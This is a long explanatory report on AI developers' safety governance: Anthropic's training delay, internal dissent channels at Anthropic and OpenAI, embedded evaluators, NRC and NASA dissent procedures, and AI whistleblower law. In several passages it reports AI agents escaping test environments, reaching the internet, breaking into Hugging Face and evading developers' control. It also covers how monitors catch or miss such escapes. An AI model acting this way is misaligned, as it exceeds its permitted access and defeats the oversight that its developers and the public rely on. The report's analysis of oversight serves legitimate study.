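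The delay cost Anthropic money, since its purchase and lease obligations for the coming year average about $8 billion every six weeks. Not all of that was wasted, because the same computers can serve customers and run smaller experiments, but the company still accepted a later start on its next product.

However, the six-week training delay probably gave the world little extra time. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of its length. An effect much shorter than the delay is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and the delay does not apply to its competitors. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and depends on its assumptions.

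A delay can also do more than postpone dangerous AI. If Anthropic's engineers use the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the new model, the fix matters even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay. To judge the delay, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic had improved by January and whether it would wait longer if the work was not finished.

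Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to stop if safeguards were missing. The November delay did not restore that commitment. Anthropic chose to delay under the discretion it had written into the policy in April, and it can use the same discretion to start again.

### Why Anthropic delayed

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. That leaves three main possibilities: employees persuaded the leaders, the leaders already wanted to slow down, or they were responding to outside criticism.

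In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. Rep. Casar wrote to Amodei about the incidents in September, complaining that the company had not released the logs or revealed how often its models had acted outside their permitted limits in the past year (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). After Coxon resigned, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency".

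The most direct attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the pause commitment. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

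Anthropic is not known to have replied to the statement directly. The statement may have prompted the delay, which followed twelve days later and dealt with part of the complaint. But rescheduling a large training run affects many teams and a great deal of computing power, so Anthropic may well have begun planning the delay before the statement appeared. Amodei ruled out an incident as the cause, but not public pressure.

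There is somewhat better evidence that the leaders already agreed with the delay when they decided on it. Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, and by then the company had spoken publicly of putting safety before speed when the two conflict. The delay fit what he had been saying for almost three months. Outside pressure may still have affected when he announced it and how much detail he gave.

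There is almost no evidence that employees persuaded the company to change its position. Two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon, and Hubinger's post shows that at least one senior manager shared his fears, but nobody has reported that staff asked for this delay or that an executive first refused it. The lack of reports is hard to interpret, because an employee who wins an argument about safety has no reason to tell anyone, while one who loses may resign and explain why in public, as Leike did at OpenAI. If Hubinger or a colleague persuaded Amodei over the autumn, the evidence is probably in private messages and meeting notes, whose dates would show whether the decision came before the Center for AI Safety's statement.

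## Channels for disagreement inside organisations

Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI can report safety problems anonymously, and both companies forbid retaliation against people who do. But neither has publicly promised a reasoned answer to someone who thinks a safety decision is wrong, and neither lets that person stop the work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA do owe their dissenters an answer.

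### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency system for incidents in which someone may be using Anthropic's services to cause harm, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which reviews companies' whistleblowing policies, found that Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel runs on NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool. An employee can open it from a personal device, describe the problem, upload documents and get a password for later messages. Reports normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the May 2025 version of that policy, Anthropic promised to investigate reported breaches, to let staff report that officer's own conduct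 to the board, and not to let non-disparagement clauses stop staff from raising safety concerns.

The anonymous channel covers only breaches of the policy. A researcher could use it to report that colleagues skipped a required test for knowledge of biological weapons, but not to object that the test, when run as the policy requires, misses a dangerous ability. She could post that objection in the forum, but no known rule obliges anyone there to answer her.

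Anthropic narrowed the channel further in February 2026, probably unintentionally, when it turned its most demanding safety conditions into recommendations for the whole industry. This left fewer rules that anyone at Anthropic could break. According to its log of changes, the company that month also gave staff more ways to report and let them ask informally whether something might be a violation. The new reporting options help employees who are unsure whether someone has broken a rule, but not those who think the rule is too weak.

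Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. The trust can approve or reject some of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which is the closest thing the company has to an outside veto. But the trustees can consider an employee's objection only if it reaches them, and Anthropic writes the reports they review.

### Raising a concern at OpenAI

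OpenAI accepts a much wider range of objections. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* of 12 January, OpenAI (2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology "could pose a risk of harm" to customers, other people or society. The policy's examples include gaps in launch processes and weak monitoring. The two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in therefore had the kind of concern that OpenAI invites.

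OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. An employee who is uncomfortable with that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance department or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. Compliance consults experts on the subject and can then pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

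The policy treats reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. If an engineer reports that a colleague has faked an expense claim, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people, and the engineer normally gets an update within 30 days. If the same engineer reports that the company's monitors miss break-ins, OpenAI sets no deadline and writes that the review is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance tells the engineer when the review is over but does not have to explain the result.

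Compliance also reviews whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information, which is not what the engineer asked. In the monitoring case, Compliance could have closed the matter after finding that the right people had decided, without anyone checking whether the monitoring was good enough.

OpenAI has a reason for the difference. An investigator can usually find out whether an expense claim was false, but competent people may disagree for years about whether a model is safe. Even so, a company can explain why it disagrees with someone without proving them wrong.

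OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes isolating someone as well as demoting or dismissing them. The company also tells staff that they may go to regulators, the police or Congress without informing it first. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among these outside authorities, and its policy counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee who takes the same worry to METR could therefore face discipline. OpenAI denies that it dismissed the three safety researchers in 2026 for such contacts, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

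A policy of this kind may not protect anyone in court. AIWI points out that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so, and that American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share could reflect how many whistleblowers report internally rather than a greater risk of retaliation. If, hypothetically, 95 percent reported internally, they would make up 95 percent of the cases even if both routes were equally risky.

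AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy. It campaigns for companies to publish these policies, so it has an interest in stressing the problem, but employees can hardly trust a procedure they have never heard of. At the time, AI companies generally kept these policies private, and OpenAI was the only exception AIWI named. Anthropic has since published its own. In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew thought the two companies' revisions could put pressure on the others.

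In their 2025 safety frameworks, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not explain how a researcher could contest a safety decision and get an answer. Google DeepMind gave decisions about dangerous models to internal councils, and Meta gave them to senior managers. xAI wrote that its employees were protected if they told government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

### Release reviews and the power to stop

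An objector has a better chance when the company already has to pause and make a decision. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes such points at OpenAI. Researchers train and test a model in a sealed environment, staff then use it for real work, and OpenAI then releases it to customers. The model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

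The move from the sealed environment to staff use matters because the model can then reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and Slack, the company's messaging service. An engineer who objects before this move is asking for a delay that customers will not notice.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, advises on releases. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision. SAG therefore can't stop a release by itself, but SSC probably can, because OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee had the authority to delay a release until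 the company had dealt with safety concerns. An employee's warning could reach SSC through Compliance, but only if Compliance chose to forward it.

Safety cases could give objectors more specific claims to challenge. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) Full safety cases are still a goal, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". Suppose such a document lists a 99 percent success rate for monitors at catching attempts to reach the internet. An engineer who has seen them miss five attempts out of 100 can challenge that figure more easily than an executive's assurance that monitoring is adequate. However, OpenAI still writes the document and judges whether it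 is good enough.

OpenAI can also now carry out a stop order faster, using a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. The model that got onto the internet in September had sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Most of that delay came after the person had started checking, however, and a faster system does not help someone who is still deciding whether to stop a model or who lacks the authority to do so. There is no known rule that lets any researcher give the order.

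Employees have more say over what OpenAI discloses after an incident. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. It had just published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers cases where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Any employee may now propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree, SAG decides. This could prevent another long silence like the one over the German wiki hijacking, but the process begins only after something has gone wrong.

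### Outside evaluators with desks at OpenAI

An evaluator embedded in the company could hear an employee's doubts without relying on that employee's managers for career advancement. OpenAI named four organisations that would provide embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR was included despite the dismissed researchers' fears, but the access is much narrower than the employee-like access Altman had promised in September.

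In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI's own models can use Slack once staff start working with them. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

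Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The assessors can talk freely with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee therefore cannot count on being able to tell these outside assessors something in confidence.

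Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that the monitors were switched off for a week. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as explaining that it can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

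Transluce's agreement with OpenAI provides a better way to escalate disagreements. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing selected tests of how OpenAI's models behave. OpenAI decides what they may see and must approve each team member. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often the ones the public knows least about. But it takes no payment, will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes directly to SSC, the committee that will also receive its complete findings. Richard Case, by contrast, never got to argue with the people "upstairs" at IBM who kept FS going.

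Of the other two assessments, METR's is the more independent. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

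GovAI recommended continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate problems in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September. Pilots of six weeks and four months are far from continuous, and evaluators can't hear about mistakes made after they leave.

### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator and NASA

Since around 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, has had a procedure for "differing professional opinions". An employee who disagrees with an agency decision on technical grounds explains the objection in writing. The agency appoints a panel of three people who did not make the decision, including one from a list the objector proposes. The panel writes a report, a senior manager decides, and the objector can appeal to the top of the agency.

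Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner had shown that vital equipment could survive earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby. The panel disagreed, and in September 2014 the agency's senior staff official rejected his appeal. The plant ran throughout, but people who had not made the original decision examined Peck's argument and explained in writing why they rejected it. Under the definitions used here, the NRC overruled him.

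NASA strengthened its procedures after losing the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven in February 2003. Foam had struck the wing during launch, and engineers wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Investigators counted three requests for pictures, none of which succeeded. Rodney Rocha, an engineer, drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

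The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, funded from headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA now has two lines of command, one for running projects and one for technical standards and safety. If an engineer formally dissents, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. The dispute then goes up both lines, as far as NASA's administrator if necessary.

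The best-known test of NASA's reformed system came in June 2006. Chief engineer Christopher Scolese and chief safety officer Bryan O'Connor declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to fly. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue. He also thought a long delay would leave too little time for the remaining flights. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not fight the decision further, because the crew could shelter on the station.

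Discovery landed safely in July, but one safe flight is little evidence of whether the two men had judged the risk correctly. Griffin had responded to their objections by addressing both the danger and the schedule, whereas OpenAI's executives reportedly responded to the warning about monitoring by addressing only the schedule. The two men who had objected kept their posts, and Scolese became NASA's acting administrator in 2009.

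| Channel | Who receives the objection | Is a reasoned answer due? | Who can stop the work? | What protects the objector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, breach of the scaling policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | No known duty to give one | Company leaders | Anonymity and a ban on retaliation |
| OpenAI, safety concern | Compliance | No, only notice that the review is over | Leadership; SSC can delay a release | Anonymity and a ban on retaliation |
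| OpenAI, outside evaluators | The evaluator, who must first involve OpenAI if it has not approved the employee | No | Nobody directly; SSC gets Transluce's full findings | Little beyond OpenAI's general policy |
| NRC, differing professional opinion | A panel of three, then a senior manager | Yes, in writing | Agency managers | A ban on retaliation |
| NASA, formal dissent | The next level in both lines of command | Yes | Managers, up to the administrator | A separate technical line of command |

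### Why managers disregard bad news

A manager may receive a warning through a channel and do nothing about it. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) uses "deaf effect" for cases in which a decision-maker fails to hear, ignores or overrules bad news and carries on with a failing project. In the paper's laboratory experiment, participants took the warning more seriously when the person giving it seemed credible. This is a drawback for anonymous channels, because hiding a researcher's name also hides the experience that could make her warning credible.

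An older experiment suggests that it also matters who receives the warning. In *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive allocating research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division to support, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. All then saw how the chosen division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. After bad results, students who had made the first choice gave that division an average of $13.1 million, compared with $9.4 million from those who had inherited the choice.

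The students all had the same figures, so the $3.7 million difference came from having made the first decision, even though spending more on a struggling division is sometimes sensible. Executives may behave differently from students with imaginary money. Case took his doubts about FS to Evans, who had backed the project from the start. The NRC avoids this conflict by using a panel that had no part in the original decision. At OpenAI, the leaders who choose a launch date can also reject SAG's advice about it.

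### The four failures at IBM

Evans asked Humphrey whether IBM could build a higher-level machine, but not whether it should. Anthropic's anonymous channel is similarly limited, because it covers whether someone broke the policy but not whether the policy is good enough. OpenAI lets employees raise almost anything, but Compliance then narrows the question to who made the decision. The outside evaluators also start from a scope that OpenAI has agreed to, although Transluce can ask for more and publish any refusals. The NRC and NASA, by contrast, let the dissenter state the question.

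None of the channels does much to reduce secrecy, which kept IBM's engineers from judging FS as a whole. An Anthropic employee outside the group that sees complete Risk Reports may not know enough to object. At OpenAI, evaluators without Slack access will miss casual remarks that might help them decide where to look. A safety case that many employees could read would help, because it would bring together evidence otherwise spread across teams.

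Nobody told Case why IBM was going ahead, so he could only repeat his warning. The NRC and NASA address this problem directly. OpenAI's safety cases might partly address it by providing reasons before anyone objects, but a general document may not cover the particular fault an employee has found.

IBM also had Case argue for FS before its review committee when he no longer believed in it. NASA makes this less likely by giving engineers a line of command outside the project, so the project's manager cannot tell them what to recommend. The AI developers have published no comparable rule. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo carries some of the same risk, because if an engineer's account can appear only in a form the company has confirmed, readers may get the company's version of its best-informed critic's views.

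### The case against stronger channels

The most obvious drawback is delay. If each objection stopped a large training run for a month, a few employees could seriously damage the company while its competitors carried on. But a company can guarantee objectors an answer without letting them stop the work. Diablo Canyon kept running while the NRC considered Peck's argument. A panel of three would take up some of its members' time but need not interrupt any computing.

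Stronger channels could also leak designs to competitors, because a panel or an evaluator has to see how a model works and each additional reader could pass that on. GovAI proposes bringing evaluators onto the developer's premises, where the developer can control access more tightly than if it sent them files. This protects designs fairly well, but it doesn't justify requiring an employee to go through OpenAI before speaking to an assessor who has already accepted the company's security rules.

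Vetoes are harder to defend. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to the first version of that policy, argued that each of the four groups involved in a decision should be able to block a risky deployment. Suppose the groups judge independently, and each wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe models and misses the danger in 30 percent of unsafe ones (invented figures). An unsafe model gets through only if all four groups miss the danger, which happens about 0.8 percent of the time (0.3^4). But at least one group would block a safe model about 34 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^4). In practice the groups would read the same reports and tend to make the same mistakes, so the vetoes would catch fewer unsafe models than this suggests.

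People can also use a veto to protect their own interests. Haanstra's challenge to System/360 was useful because Brooks's team had to answer it, but he was defending his own division's best-selling computer. If he had held a veto, IBM might never have sold System/360.

NASA administrator Michael Griffin's 2006 decision to launch the space shuttle suggests a compromise. His chief engineer and safety officer could withhold their approval, and he could launch anyway, but only by taking responsibility for the decision himself. OpenAI could do something similar without giving anyone a new veto. Whenever its leaders rejected a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group or went ahead despite an employee's formal objection, they would sign a written explanation and send it to the objector and to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

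## Laws that protect employees who report AI risks

Employees may be unable to enforce a company's own ban on retaliation in court, but some laws give them protection they can enforce. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, bars employers from punishing staff who report illegal conduct to the government or their superiors. Since January 2026, it has also protected certain employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. The European Union protects more kinds of worker, but only if they report breaches of its rules. A broader US bill has made no known progress since senators introduced it in May 2025. None of these laws clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to a private evaluator such as METR.

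### Who is covered in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) adds to the protection in section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry who reasonably believe that their employer has broken a law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. LawAI says its main gap is that it doesn't cover serious risks to the public when no law has been broken.

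SB 53 partly fills that gap at "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year are classed as "large" and have extra duties.

Only "covered employees" are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone or a theft of model weights that causes damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that most safety staff probably qualify and that security engineers might too, but a court could read the definition much more narrowly. An engineer who works on training software and notices a danger by chance may have to find a law that the company has broken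 in order to be protected.

California's legislature narrowed the group of employees the bill would protect before passing it. Several early supporters regretted the change, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

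1. Giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. Evading the control of its developer or user.

The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack by agents without oversight, but nobody has reported deaths or damage on that scale. To be protected, an employee who had warned about poor monitoring beforehand would have needed reasonable cause to expect something much worse, such as agents disabling the computers of many hospitals at once. SB 53 gives no figure for how likely the harm has to be.

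LawAI worries that employees will keep quiet because they cannot tell whether a danger is large enough to qualify. It also notes that hundreds of deaths might not qualify if they happened separately, and that a cyberattack directed by a person falls outside the second category.

### Whether 10^26 operations is still the right threshold

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. SB 53 also counts later training, so a model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed the law's 10^26 threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. But *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures already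 include this later training.

The threshold misses many of the leading companies' models but still seems to capture the companies themselves, because a company needs only one model above it to count as a frontier developer. In January 2026 LawAI listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers. Anthropic probably qualifies too, because McCandlish said "most" rather than "all", and a commenter replying to backslashN thought its largest models might exceed the threshold. Developers usually keep these totals secret, so outsiders cannot check.

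SB 53 lets covered employees at a qualifying company report dangers from any of its general-purpose models, although the company itself must report incidents only for models above a size threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. A covered employee at OpenAI could still have reported the underlying danger if it was serious enough.

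Nobody at a company that has never crossed the training-compute threshold gets the new protection, however capable its models are. As training becomes more efficient, more companies could build capable models without crossing it. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027.

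### Reporting a danger and suing over retaliation

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them at work, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. SB 53 does not expressly protect an employee who discloses a risk publicly, even in an emergency.

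SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The developer must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. OpenAI's policy promises less for safety concerns and sets no deadline for them. But SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to explain why it disagrees with a report.

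An employee needs only good faith to use the reporting channel, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. The company is also free to try to identify who wrote an anonymous report. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel correctly, lose her job and have no claim under SB 53.

If she sues, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If a judge is 55 percent sure that the report contributed and 60 percent sure that the company would have dismissed her anyway, she should win, because 60 percent is too low to count as clear and convincing.

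A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. An employee who wins can recover her legal fees. LawAI puts the state's own penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, about what Anthropic took in every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026. Damages from an employee's lawsuit could cost a company much more.

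SB 53 also turns some company promises into legal duties by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a company promises a test before release in its framework and managers skip it, any employee may report the violation under section 1102.5, even one who is not a "covered employee" under SB 53. However, the company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A rewrite like Anthropic's in February 2026, which the company announced and explained, would not by itself be a violation that staff could report.

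### The European rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, under Article 87 of the Act. The directive sets minimum standards that member states write into their own laws. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. To be protected, people who report a breach need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. A breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without plainly violating it.

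Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A worker may instead report directly to the authorities. The worker may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the worker has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

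The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask them questions and update them on their report. Until August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive protected someone who used the tool only if the report also concerned an area the directive covered, such as product safety.

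The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models normally start at 10^25 operations, the threshold Anthropic now proposes for California. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, which gives their staff more possible breaches to report. But the EU whistleblower directive works through the laws and courts of member states. A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report but would probably struggle to use European law to challenge a dismissal in California, while a colleague employed in Dublin would be in a much better position.

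### The federal bill

Republican and Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, and it went to the committee responsible for labour. The *S. 1792* page on LegisLetter, an unofficial bill tracker, still listed it there in June 2026, and no later progress is known.

The federal bill would protect people who report security failures, violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. It has no threshold of 50 deaths. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who discloses that a model causes emotional attachment and contributes to psychotic episodes. Those harms would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but the federal bill could cover the disclosure. OpenAI found early signs of such attachment when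 it tested GPT-4o.

The bill would also cover contractors, unpaid advisers and interns, according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a summary of the bill. Companies could not use confidentiality or arbitration agreements to prevent protected reports. Workers could give trade secrets to the relevant oversight bodies but not to the public, and could go to federal court if the Department of Labor took more than 180 days to decide their complaints. LegisLetter lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies.

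| Law | People it protects | What they may report | Main recipients | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | Government agencies and certain people inside the company | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53's rules for developers | Attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company | In force |
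| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public in some cases | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Federal bill | Employees, contractors, advisers and interns | Security failures, violations and substantial dangers | The company, federal authorities and Congress | Not law |

### A memo saying that a flagship project will not work

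Suppose a frontier developer in California demotes an engineer after she writes a memo like Sowa's Memo 125. In it, she argues that the company's next flagship model will be slower than the current one, that the teams building it have made conflicting assumptions, and that customers won't want it.

She probably has no claim under SB 53. She is unlikely to be a covered employee because she designs systems and is not responsible for the risk of safety incidents. Her objection would not qualify either, because the more than $1 billion that Future Systems reportedly cost IBM was money spent on a failed project, not property damaged in an incident. A collapse in the share price would not count because SB 53 expressly excludes losses in the value of equity. Section 1102.5 does not help her because building a bad product is legal.

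The engineer's position could change if executives were telling investors that the project was on schedule when they knew it was not. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies who disclose securities fraud. Anthropic has been publicly traded since November. But the engineer would have to report that executives were misleading investors, not just that the design was poor.

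The memo could also raise a safety objection, for example that the planned monitoring cannot detect agents leaving their test environment and that such an escape could lead to a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 might protect her for that part of the memo if she were a covered employee and sent it to her manager. It would not protect her for sending it to colleagues with no authority over her or power to investigate, although Sowa's memo was influential partly because it circulated so widely.

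### A researcher dismissed after dealings with an evaluator

Now suppose a frontier developer in California dismisses a safety researcher who has been exchanging messages with an outside evaluator. She says the company is punishing her for reporting a danger, while the company says she disclosed confidential information. These are the facts that would decide a claim under SB 53:

| Question | Useful evidence | Effect on the case |
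|---|---|---|
| Was she a covered employee? | Her contract and actual duties | If she was an employee but not a covered one, she would have to rely on section 1102.5 |
| What did she report? | Her memos and messages | She needs reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger or a violation |
| Whom did she tell, and when? | Recipients and dates | SB 53 covers her manager and the attorney general, but not a private evaluator |
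| Did a protected report contribute to her dismissal? | Executives' messages and the origin of the investigation | She must show that it more likely than not did |
| Would the company have dismissed her anyway? | Written rules, the material she sent and penalties for similar breaches | The company needs clear and convincing evidence |

If she told only the evaluator, she would probably lose under SB 53, even if she was right about the danger and the company resented her for pointing it out. Suppose instead that she told her manager in March that the monitors were failing, and sent the evaluator a confidential document in May. SB 53 could protect the March report, but that would not excuse the May disclosure. The company would win if it proved that it would have dismissed anyone who sent that document. Evidence that it had warned a salesperson for a similar leak, rather than dismissing them,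 would weaken its defence.

Few of these questions can be answered from public information about the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026. Their accounts of the dismissals concern contact with outside groups and access to an executive's email, not a particular warning to a manager or an authority. Two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring, and executives are among the recipients SB 53 covers. If either employee was among the three, and the danger they described was serious enough, OpenAI might have to prove that it would have dismissed that person even without the warning.

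None of the three is publicly known to have filed a lawsuit or an official retaliation complaint. They still have time to complain to California's labour commissioner, because the deadline is generally one year, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

### Lawsuits and enforcement so far

No enforcement of SB 53's whistleblower rules is publicly known. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. These summaries may show whether anyone is using the law.

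California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over safety, as *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

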